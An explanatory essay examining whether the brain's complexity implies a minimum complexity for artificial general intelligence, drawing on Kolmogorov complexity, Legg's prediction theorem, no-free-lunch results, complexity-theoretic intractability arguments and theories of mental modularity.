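# Does the complexity of human intelligence set a minimum for artificial general intelligence?

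## The argument from human complexity and the background it needs

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can perform roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can do or learn. The usual model for such a system is the human mind, which is complex. It runs on a brain of about 86 billion nerve cells, in regions that differ in structure and function. Infants are born with drives and expectations, and each generation inherits knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. Some researchers infer that any machine of comparable ability must be at least as complex. Others reply that evolution produces complicated designs even where simple ones would do, so the brain's complexity is weak evidence of how complex an AGI must be.

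We can call this inference the argument from human complexity. People tend to state it in one sentence, but it needs four separate premises to get from the brain to a forecast about machines, and a critic may reject one and accept the other three.

### What people mean by AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge, according to the history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Under Gubrud's definition, an AGI must rival the brain in complexity, so a simple AGI is impossible by definition. Later definitions mostly dropped complexity and kept ability. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks,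 Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores machines on ten broad abilities taken from psychological tests for people.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. He distrusts lists of skills as a measure because a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

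The choice of definition matters for the argument. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how a machine must do the work or whether it must resemble a person. Hendrycks and colleagues tie the target closely to the human profile, including the ability to keep a musical beat. The more human detail a target contains, the easier it is to believe that only something of human complexity could meet it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises the sharper objection that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. If that is right, "comparable ability" means matching one particular set of talents, and the minimum complexity needed for that set need not be the minimum for generality.

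Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted. In George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than people are and would have read far less. Bach therefore thinks today's machines are too big, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that they are too simple.

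### What evolution built, and how

A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA. The human genome has about three billion chemical letters, with a copy in nearly every cell. Some stretches, called genes, specify proteins, and others control when and where cells make them. The brain develops as cells divide, migrate and connect according to local chemical rules, not from a picture of the finished brain in the genome. Experience then alters the connections.

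Genomes vary because copying introduces errors and sexual reproduction shuffles the resulting variants. Through natural selection, a variant that helps its carriers leave more offspring becomes more common, and over many generations it can spread through a whole species. Selection works piecemeal because it can hardly spread several new genes that help only when they occur together. Suppose an eye needed five new genes at once, and a fifth of the population carried each of them. If the genes occurred independently, one individual in 3,125 would have all five, and most of its children would not inherit the full set.

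Natural selection can favour a patch of light-sensitive skin because the patch is useful alone. Once every member of the species has the patch, a slight hollow that reveals the direction of the light becomes useful too, and a lens helps only after there is a hollow to put it in. Each addition must be useful given what is already there, so later parts come to depend on earlier ones, and the earlier ones become hard to remove. Brains evolved in the same way, so biologists expect them to have layers. For the same reason, a critic may wonder how much of the layering an engineer designing from scratch would keep.

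Five brain regions matter most for what follows. The cortex, the folded outer sheet, supports perception, language, planning and deliberate movement. The striatum, beneath the cortex, receives input from most of it, helps to select actions and changes in response to reward. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains most of the brain's neurons. It corrects movements as they happen and also seems to contribute to thought. The hypothalamus, about the size of an almond, regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord, keeps breathing and heartbeat going, and contains circuits for reflexes such as turning the eyes towards a sudden movement.

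Ordinary behaviour uses all of these parts of the brain together. When a hungry person reaches for bread, signals from the hypothalamus make food more attractive, the cortex identifies the loaf, the striatum helps select reaching rather than talking, and the cerebellum steadies the hand. The brainstem meanwhile keeps the person awake and upright.

### How engineers train a neural network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers usually begin with random weights, so the first outputs are noise. They supply data and an objective, which is a formula for scoring the output. For a large language model, the data is mostly text, and the basic objective is to predict the next word. Given the opening of a sentence, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the formula gives a larger penalty the lower the probability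 of the actual one. A procedure called backpropagation calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the penalty. The training program adds up the penalties over a large batch of text, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and moves on to the next batch. A large model goes through many thousands of these rounds and predicts many billions of words during training.

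Training accumulates small improvements, as natural selection does, but it calculates the direction of each adjustment instead of relying on chance variation. Engineers write a fairly short specification (the structure of the network, the objective, and the rule for updating the weights), and training produces an enormous table of numbers that nobody wrote. Whether "the complexity of the system" refers to the specification or the table depends on the measure, and the two can differ by many orders of magnitude.

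A narrow objective can also produce broad abilities. Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's argument that predicting text well requires knowing grammar and a good deal about the world, so a language model that masters this one task acquires the means to do many others.

### The four premises

In this argument, a subsystem is a part of a mind or machine with its own function, inputs and outputs, and a layer is a level of organisation that depends on the levels below it.

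1. *Parts.* Many interacting, layered subsystems produce human general intelligence.
2. *Need.* The generality of human intelligence depends on those subsystems.
3. *Transfer.* Any system of comparable ability needs at least as much complexity.
4. *Supply.* Developers cannot obtain that complexity cheaply.

Some AI researchers also accept the parts premise. Hendrycks and colleagues write that human cognition is "a complex architecture composed of many distinct abilities honed by evolution". Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, divide it into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and stress that these overlap and build on one another. They also suppose that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty would probably fail at some tasks that most people can do, which is close to the need premise.

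But we can't infer the mind's mechanisms directly from a list of its abilities. The ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use derive mainly from factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. This is good evidence about how human performance varies, but only indirect evidence about the mechanisms behind it. Two abilities might share one mechanism, or a single ability might need several. Researchers have long disagreed about how many specialized mechanisms the mind has. Chollet describes two extreme views, one in which the mind is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms shaped by evolution, and another in which it is a blank slate that learns whatever it encounters. Alan Turing leaned towards the blank-slate view in 1950, when he compared the child's brain to a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".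 Chollet thinks both views are probably wrong.

The argument's largest step is from the need premise, which concerns only the human design, to the transfer premise, which extends it to machines. Petrol cars depend on spark plugs, but it doesn't follow that electric cars do. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, however it does it, and think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out to be irrelevant to machines. Language may be an example. People who lose their speech through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, whereas Agüera y Arcas sees no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities in language models. Such a model could still be as complex as a brain in some other way, so the transfer premise is easier to defend if it requires machines to match only the *amount* of complexity, not the particular parts.

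The parts, need and transfer premises together give a lower bound on the complexity of AGI. Let H be the complexity of the machinery on which human generality depends. The parts and need premises are reasons to think H is large, and the transfer premise adds that every system of comparable ability has complexity of at least H. The supply premise is needed only to conclude that AGI is difficult or distant, because a minimum complexity does not by itself imply a minimum amount of effort or time. If training can produce the required structure in a model's weights, developers might meet a very high minimum without designing much themselves. A simple design might also take a century to find. Anyone who argues from "the brain is complicated" to "AGI is far off" therefore has to defend the supply premise separately, and casual versions of the argument often leave it unstated.

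The argument also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version claims that no system less complex than human intelligence could have comparable abilities, whatever its design. One working counterexample would refute it. The weak version claims that human complexity is some evidence of difficulty, which is harder to refute because it holds even if the evidence is slight.

How slight this evidence is depends on what evolution would have done if a simple design had been available. Suppose someone starts at even odds on whether any simple design for general intelligence exists. They think a complex human brain was 95 per cent likely if no simple design exists, and 30 per cent likely if one does. Learning that the brain is complex should then raise their confidence that no simple design exists from 50 to 76 per cent. If they replace the 30 per cent with 90, because evolution complicates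 nearly everything, their confidence rises only to 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that people who agree the brain is complex can still disagree over how surprising that would be if a simpler design could work.

Forecasts of how soon AGI could come, and whether it would come suddenly, depend partly on the answer. If all four premises hold, developers have many parts to build and fit together, so one would expect slow progress with many partial successes. If the transfer premise fails, there may be a compact design that nobody has thought of yet. Its discovery would be very hard to date in advance and could bring a large jump in ability, though how large is a separate debate. The bound could also hold while the supply premise fails, because training produces the complexity. In that case the timing depends mostly on computing power, data and training methods, and the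 number of subsystems in the brain is a poor basis for forecasting it.

### An early use of the argument

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, used a version of the argument in a long 2015 essay comparing the brain with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The essay is now dated, since it predates the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and uses the image classifier as its standard of comparison. But it explains the reasoning in unusual detail.

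A neuron's branching inputs, the dendrites, can produce electrical spikes, and Dettmers took this to mean that one neuron does work comparable to a small image-recognition network. He multiplied this work across the brain's cells, mostly those of the cerebellum, and got about 10²¹ operations per second for the whole brain. He regarded this as a lower bound because it left out the chemistry of proteins and genes. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 0.58 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on practical work. Closing the gap would take 21 doublings, which put brain-like hardware in 2037 if Moore's law (the steady doubling of computing power) held, in 2053 at the average pace of the previous sixty years, and in 2078 if each doubling took three years. Dettmers thought a date after 2080 was more realistic.

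A sceptic could answer that better algorithms would need less computation than a brain does. Dettmers called this arrogant. He argued that because neurons use a lot of energy, evolution must have optimised them heavily for the calories available. The brain has hundreds of types of neuron in distinct circuits, and similar circuits appear in species that diverged hundreds of millions of years ago, which he took as a sign that the circuits are optimal. The deep-learning equivalent would be ten thousand different network architectures, carefully combined. He granted some truth to the reply that aeroplanes fly on simpler principles than birds, but asked how anyone would decide which details matter.

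The point about calories is the best of these because it gives a reason to doubt that the brain is full of idle machinery, but it shows less than Dettmers wanted. Pressure to save energy affects how many neurons an animal keeps and how often they fire much more directly than how many *kinds* it has. Shared circuits may be optimal, or they may have lasted because too much else came to depend on them. The headline number, in operations per second, measures how much work a system does rather than how complex its design is, and even a ten-line program can keep a supercomputer busy for a year. The essay's dates come from its hardware estimate, and complexity of design enters only through the assumption that no leaner method would work.

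Dettmers is still sceptical about AGI, but for different reasons. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues from the physics of computing. He says that moving data around a chip takes increasing resources relative to calculating with it, that graphics processors stopped improving much in performance per cost around 2018, and that each further step in AI requires exponentially more resources. He concluded that scaling had perhaps one or two years left. He also counts physical work as part of AGI, which makes it harder to achieve. He discusses brains mainly as another example of an energy limit.

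The post describes the transformer, which repeats two basic operations, as close to physically optimal. In 2015 Dettmers had doubted that anything with a simple general architecture could match the brain's information processing. The two positions are compatible, since the best use of a chip might still fall short of a person, but he no longer bases his argument on the brain's complexity. A week later Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presented a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level chip software. Fu's argument is also about chips rather than the brain's hundreds of neuron types. He holds that developers badly underuse the chips they already have, and that designing software and hardware together could improve performance by another order of magnitude.

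## What complexity measures, and what has been proved about its minimum

The argument from human complexity compares a brain with a machine nobody has built, so it needs a unit for H, the complexity of the machinery behind human generality. Dettmers used operations per second, which measures computational work. Four other quantities come closer to what people mean when they call the brain complex.

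*Design complexity* is the length of the shortest description of the rules that build or train a system. *Finished complexity* is the length of the shortest description of the system after development, learning or training. For a language model, design complexity covers the engineers' specification, and finished complexity covers the trained weights. Anatomists and engineers more often count the *number and depth of interacting parts*, meaning how many subsystems there are and how many layers they form. *Search effort* is the computation or trial and error needed to find a working design. It depends on the process that found the system, so identical machines can differ in search effort if one developer was lucky.

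Counting parts is the most intuitive of these measures and the least exact, because someone has to decide what counts as a part. The count can also differ greatly from description length. A spreadsheet with one formula copied down a million rows, each using the result above it, has a million interacting parts but can be described in a line or two. A table of a million random digits has no interacting parts, and usually its shortest description is about as long as the table. Dettmers's hundreds of neuron types are a parts count, and converting that count to a description length would require an account of how each type differs from the others.

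### Kolmogorov complexity

"Shortest description" has an exact meaning in mathematics. Choose a universal computer U, which is one that can run any program, and write both programs and objects as strings of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, illustrate complexity with two strings of a million digits. "One million ones" completely describes the first string, so its complexity is tiny. The second string records a million coin tosses, and its shortest description is probably about a million bits long.

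Changing U can change K by only a limited amount. If V is another universal computer, a programmer can write an interpreter that lets U run V's programs. Putting the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for U, so K measured on U is at most K measured on V plus the interpreter's length. The same holds with U and V exchanged. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on x, so the choice of computer hardly matters for large objects. It can matter a great deal for small ones, since an engineer could build a computer with a one-bit instruction that prints a particular object. A claim that one mind is a few hundred bits simpler than another would be meaningless, because a different choice of computer could reverse it.

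More seriously, no program can calculate K for every object. Compressing a file gives an upper bound, but failing to compress it further doesn't prove that no shorter description exists. Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory, showed that a consistent set of axioms can prove lower bounds of the form "K(x) is greater than m" for particular objects only up to some fixed m. Nobody can therefore measure the brain's complexity and use the result as a minimum for machines.

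The argument depends on the smallest complexity of any system with abilities comparable to a human's. The brain is one such system, so even an exact figure for its complexity would give only an upper limit on that minimum. K is highest for random objects, so a full description of one person's brain would include the accidental position of every cell, and most of that detail has nothing to do with intelligence. The transfer premise requires a lower limit, and establishing one means proving something about every possible design, including those nobody has thought of.

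### From training code to trained system

Design complexity and finished complexity have a simple mathematical relation. Suppose an engineer trains a network using some code, some data and a random seed, which is a number from which the computer generates its "random" choices, such as the starting weights. With the seed fixed, the same run always produces the same network. Now write a single program that contains the shortest descriptions of the code, the data and the seed, one after another, with a short instruction in front: unpack all three, run the training, print the result. This program prints the trained system, so the system's complexity cannot exceed the program's length:

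K(trained system) ≤ K(training code) + K(data) + K(random seed) + constant

The constant is the length of the instruction that precedes the descriptions. This assumes a format that lets the computer determine where each description ends; otherwise, the sum needs a few more bits to mark the boundaries. The sum must also include any other source of variation. If chips round numbers differently from run to run, the record of those differences belongs with the seed, and if the system learns by acting in the world, everything it receives from the world counts as data.

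The right-hand side of the bound doesn't include computing time. A month of training on a thousand chips raises the bound no more than a minute on a laptop does, so if a trained system is far more complex than its code, the excess came from the data or the seed. Complexity from the seed is mostly useless noise. A language model gets its knowledge from the data, and nobody had to design the text of the internet for that purpose, which is already a reason to doubt the supply premise if H means finished complexity. For a large language model the bound is loose, because the training text usually takes up more storage than the weights, and the size of the weights file is then the tighter limit.

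People roughly fit the same pattern. The genome corresponds to the code, experience to the data, and chance events in development to the seed. At two bits a letter, the genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, but an adult mind can be far more complex than anything the genome specifies. If the argument from human complexity is about adults, a machine might meet the bound by reading. If it is about what people inherit, H is limited by the size of the genome.

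### Pi and self-play

Something can look as complicated as any object of its size and still follow from a very short rule. The decimal digits of pi, for example, pass the usual statistical tests for randomness. A compression program that looks for repeated patterns will find few it can use in the first billion digits, and will need about 3.3 bits per digit, or 415 megabytes, to store them. But a program of less than a kilobyte can calculate the same digits from a formula in minutes on a desktop computer. Their true complexity is therefore at least 400,000 times smaller than the compressed file.

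A game-playing network trained by self-play also has a short description, but producing the network takes far more work. The engineer supplies the rules of the game, a network with random weights and a procedure for learning from wins and losses. The program then plays against itself and adjusts the weights after each batch of games, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did for chess in 2017. It generates every game it learns from, so it uses no outside data. Suppose the network has 20 million weights of 32 bits each, or 80 megabytes, and the code is one megabyte. By the inequality, the trained network's complexity is at most about one megabyte plus a small seed, however well it plays.

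Anyone who has only the short description must repeat the training to get the player back. If training takes 40 million games of 100 moves, with 800 evaluations of the network for each move, that is 3.2 trillion evaluations. The amount of computation also depends heavily on the search method. There are 2 to the power of 640 million possible settings of those weights, and a developer who tried them at random would never finish. The 3.2 trillion evaluations also leave out the work of discovering the recipe, which took researchers decades. Vanessa Kosoy's conjecture about the difficulty of designing AGI concerns the search for such a recipe.

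### A proved lower bound

In one setting, a general ability provably requires complexity. Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), considered programs that predict the next bit of an endless sequence from the bits so far. A predictor may use unlimited time, memory and data, and it counts as having learned a sequence if, from some point on, every prediction is right. The only requirement is that the predictor be computable, which means that it eventually stops and gives an answer for every possible input.

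Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least about n. The proof uses a diagonal argument, a standard method of building an object that defeats a given program at every step.

1. Take any computable predictor p.
2. Run p on the empty string and write down the opposite of its prediction. Run p on that one bit and write down the opposite again. Continue for ever, and call the resulting sequence ω.
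3. The predictor p is wrong about every bit of ω, so it never learns ω.
4. A short program generates ω. It consists of the shortest program for p and a fixed loop that flips each prediction. If the loop has length c, then K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.
5. Suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Since p cannot learn ω, the complexity of ω must be greater than n, and therefore K(p) > n − c.

Making the predictor probabilistic doesn't help, because the loop can estimate which bit p assigns the lower probability and write that one. Legg concludes that "only very complex algorithms can be truly powerful predictors".

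The bound is also nearly exact, because Legg showed that a predictor of complexity n + O(log n), meaning n plus a term that grows no faster than the logarithm of n, is enough. Consider all programs up to n bits long. Some print for ever and the others eventually stop printing. Let h be the number that print for ever. The predictor stores h. To predict the next bit, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed enough bits, discards those that disagree with the sequence so far, and copies the next bit from the first remaining program in a fixed order. Early on, it may copy from a program that will soon stop printing. After enough bits, only the h programs that print for ever can reach the required length, and the wrong ones among them will already have disagreed with the sequence, so all later predictions are right.

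Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, or roughly 1,021 bits when n is 1,000. No algorithm can work out in general which programs will keep printing, so the designer must store h rather than compute it. h accounts for nearly all the complexity that the theorem requires.

### Why the theorem gives no minimum for minds

Legg's result has the form that the transfer premise needs, since it covers every possible design. But it applies only to a learner that can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to n, and people fall far short of that. A short program can generate a sequence that looks random to anybody without the program, and no one could learn to predict it from the bits alone. People predict some sequences well and others of equal complexity very badly, so an AGI that matched people would not have to meet the theorem's condition.

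The theorem also gives no numerical minimum for AGI without a value for n. Even at n = 1,000 bits, which is 125 bytes or about two lines of text, a predictor that could learn every sequence of that complexity would be superhuman in some respects. For the bound to reach the size of the genome, n would have to be around six billion.

Simple predictors can learn some complex sequences. Legg's simplest example is a predictor that always answers 0, which will learn any sequence that begins with a random string, however long, and continues with zeros forever. A slightly longer program can learn any sequence that repeats a random string. If that string is a billion bits long, the program is still a few lines, but it must store the string to predict well, so the finished system holds a billion bits that its designer never wrote. The theorem bounds design complexity, which is the complexity of the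 learner's own program, and what the learner has learned can be far more complex.

Another result in Legg's paper further weakens the bound as evidence about minds. One small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce within 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n bits, it runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, keeps those whose output matches, and predicts the next bit from the first match. A sequence therefore requires a complex predictor only if it takes more than exponential time to generate, and no practical process produces such sequences. A learner with unlimited time needs only a short program of fixed length to learn the regularities of any world that a computer could simulate at reasonable speed.

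That result nearly refutes the strong version of the argument if running time is ignored. But the small predictor is useless in practice. After 100 bits, it needs up to about 2²⁰², or 6 × 10⁶⁰, steps for a single prediction, and there is no guaranteed limit on how many mistakes it makes before its predictions become consistently correct. Legg pointed out that the interesting problem is to limit the resources of both the sequence and the predictor and to account for how quickly the predictor learns, which he called much more difficult. A minimum complexity for a learner that is both fast and general might exist, but it doesn't follow from his theorem.

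Legg also proved that once n passes a certain limit, no consistent formal system can prove of any particular program that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though infinitely many such programs exist. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor named in it. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts its being complex. Legg put the limit at around n = 1,000 and concluded that the search for very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Engineers already work that way when they train and test networks, so the result is less discouraging than it sounds.

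### Short definitions that no computer can run

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, can look like a counterexample to Legg's theorem, because it takes only a few lines to define and rapidly learns to predict any computable sequence. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of length L a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and it predicts by combining the programs' outputs according to weight. Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the idea from prediction to action. It defines an agent that considers all programs that might be its environment, weights them the same way, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

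Neither definition is a working design, because using it would require knowing which programs ever produce the data, and no algorithm can decide this in general. The definitions don't conflict with Legg's theorem, which covers only computable predictors. Researchers have built computable methods based on similar ideas, including compression schemes that also serve as predictors, and Legg noted that these can learn some complex sequences but not others. AIXI is good evidence that one can *specify* ideal general intelligence briefly, but the argument from human complexity is about systems that run.

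### No free lunch, and Occam's reply

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to support the need for built-in complexity. They show that if every possible problem is equally likely, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other. Suppose there are four mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, and all 16 possible combinations are equally likely. After someone learns the truth about three of them, two combinations still fit, one with the fourth mushroom edible and one with it poisonous, so every method of guessing is right half the time. With ten possible labels instead of two, every method would be wrong nine times in ten.

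People often cite these theorems to argue that a general-purpose learner is impossible and that designers must build in knowledge of each domain. If that were right, a mind that can handle many domains would need many specialised priors. A prior, or inductive bias, is what a learner favours before it has seen any data.

Lattimore and Hutter reply that the trouble comes from treating all problems as equally likely. On that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence about the colour of the sky tomorrow. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses, is a more sensible starting point, and Solomonoff's weights express it as a formula. Lattimore and Hutter proved that some algorithm beats chance under those weights. The result is "extremely weak", as they put it, because the algorithm in their proof gains its advantage from cases in which every known example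 has the same label, by guessing that the rest have it too. They then described a stronger algorithm that does well on all structured problems if it gets good training examples, but a computer can only approach its answers in the limit.

The exchange neither strengthens nor weakens the need premise much. A learner must have some prior, but that prior can be a general preference for simplicity, which can be stated briefly and applies to every domain that has structure. The no-free-lunch theorems have no bearing on whether specialised priors are worth having for the time and data they save.

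### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

All of these results allow unlimited computing time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) concluded that finding a human-like system by learning from examples would take an astronomical amount of time. They present this as a mathematical proof that nobody will build AGI by machine learning in the next few decades.

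They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with the behaviour people show in them. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit, that gives a human-like response to a new situation slightly more often than random guessing would. The program's advantage over guessing may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of their length. Other conditions also favour her. Her data has no errors, and a suitable program is certain to exist. She may use any learning method, even one nobody has invented yet, and she has to succeed only some of the time.

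The proof shows that if Ingenia had a fast method, she could also solve a problem known to be hard, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, one receives samples of strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Ingenia could run her method on the samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this several times. She would answer "perfect" if the best program beat chance, and "chance" otherwise. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a fast algorithm, so Ingenia's task must be NP-hard as well.

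Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that existing AI systems are "decoys" that fail to capture human behaviour even approximately. They also argue that engineers cannot get round the result by building separate capacities and joining them, because a fast way to build and join them would also be a fast way to solve the whole problem.

The weak point in the proof is the distribution, D. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, observed that D begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof needs it to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance are unrelated to human behaviour, so a method that learned human behaviour quickly might fail on them completely without producing a contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method learns *every* efficiently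 sampled distribution, but computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy tested the proof by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The mathematics would be the same if D were the photographs and labels of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, so the proof would show that no one can learn to classify those photographs. Neural networks have done so since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

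Guerzhoy doubts one possible defence of van Rooij and colleagues' argument, that human behaviour includes even the functions that are hardest to learn because people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. Human working memory is small, and learning becomes much easier if the data includes the written steps. If the data leaves them out, the task becomes artificial, like predicting encrypted messages without the key. Human behaviour is also highly structured, so a learner with a suitable prior may succeed where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that learning human behaviour is infeasible, and doesn't claim to have proved that it is feasible.

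Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Language models are also an awkward case for the conclusions drawn from it. For them, the situation is the text so far and the behavior is the next word a person wrote, which they predict far better than chance. That doesn't contradict a theorem about how the required computation grows as situations get longer, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that today's systems fail even Ingenia's low standard. Even a repaired proof would concern only the computation needed to find a program. It assumes that a program of limited length exists, so it could support the supply premise but not the transfer premise.

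### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The step from "NP-hard" to "impossibly slow" depends on the unproved assumption that two classes of problems, P and NP, are different. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have fast algorithms, and NP is the class in which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. A typical hard case is finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but finding one is, as far as anyone knows, very slow. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they were equal, Perfect-vs-Chance would no longer count as intractable, and the argument of van Rooij and colleagues would fail whatever D was.

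Even if P and NP differ, an NP-hard problem need not take exponential time. To argue that a problem does, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each can be true. ETH states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ETH is false, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, and Anthropic then released its own. Lance Fortnow set out the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, and that exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. Simpler proofs soon followed,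 including one reported a month later in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

The algorithm won't help anyone solve a practical problem faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he expects no version of it will ever beat the methods engineers already use for such formulas. It also doesn't give a faster algorithm for many other NP problems. The best algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of n cities, still takes about 2ⁿ steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

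With ETH refuted, the common claim that building AGI takes exponential time because the task is NP-hard needs a separate argument, because it relied on ETH or a similar assumption. The results that researchers derived from ETH have also lost that support, though they may still be true. If P and NP differ, NP-hardness still rules out an algorithm that is fast in every case, but the running time might grow much more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Legg's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorems are unaffected, since neither depends on ETH or on whether P equals NP.

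P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof from people or machines in his lifetime. But a proof that P and NP differ would not settle how hard AGI is to build, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P and NP could differ while neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

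## How many interacting subsystems human cognition has

Counts of the brain's parts range from two to more than five thousand. One hypothesis divides the brain into two subsystems. An old anatomical map divides each half of the cortex into 52 areas, a newer one divides it into 180, and two recent catalogues of the mouse brain each list about 5,000 cell types. These figures can all be right because they count different things. The parts premise concerns subsystems that interact to produce general intelligence, and the need premise adds that human intelligence would no longer be general without them.

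### Modules and layers

The word "module" has at least two meanings in this debate. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor used it for a mental system that handles one kind of input quickly and automatically, without access to most of what the person knows. Visual illusions are the standard evidence. Someone who has measured two lines and found them equal may still see one as longer, because the visual system doesn't use the measurement. Fodor thought that perception and the decoding of speech worked this way but that reasoning did not, since almost anything a person knows can be relevant to a conclusion. If he was right, even a complete list of modules would not explain reasoning, the most general part of human thinking.

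The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides use "module" more broadly, for a mechanism that natural selection shaped to solve a recurring problem, such as avoiding predators or noticing when someone cheats in an exchange. They define it by its function, and it may draw on information from elsewhere in the mind. They expect many such mechanisms, including some that do the reasoning Fodor excluded from his modules. Evidence that the mind's mechanisms are not sealed off from each other therefore does not necessarily count against their view.

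Subsystems form layers when some depend on others. A mind could have hundreds of modules in a single layer, like the apps on a phone, and losing one would remove only one ability. Another mind could have only a few subsystems, each dependent on the one below, so that damage near the bottom would disable everything above it. The need premise is more plausible for the second kind of mind.

### Yudkowsky's five levels

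Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defended a deep stack. He described human intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised subsystems that depend on one another, and he distinguished five levels:

- *Code* is the lowest level, which means neurons in a brain and program code in a machine.
- *Sensory modalities*, such as vision, process incoming signals and also supply mental imagery.
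- *Concepts* are reusable patterns that the mind abstracts from experience.
- *Thoughts* combine concepts for a particular occasion.
- *Deliberation* is a sequence of thoughts directed at a problem.

Someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a doorway uses all five. Neurons run the visual system, which supplies an image of the sofa. The concepts "sofa" and "upright" combine into the thought of a sofa standing on its end. The person then deliberates, trying that arrangement mentally, rejecting it and trying another.

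Yudkowsky compared the subsystems to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the rest of the body rather than performing an outside task such as chasing prey. A person without a heart stops functioning altogether. He thought many parts of the mind had internal jobs of this kind. He thought the dependence arose because our ancestors had elaborate senses long before they had general intelligence, and the newer abilities made use of existing circuits. He suspected that this happened even where a human designer would have chosen a separate subsystem.

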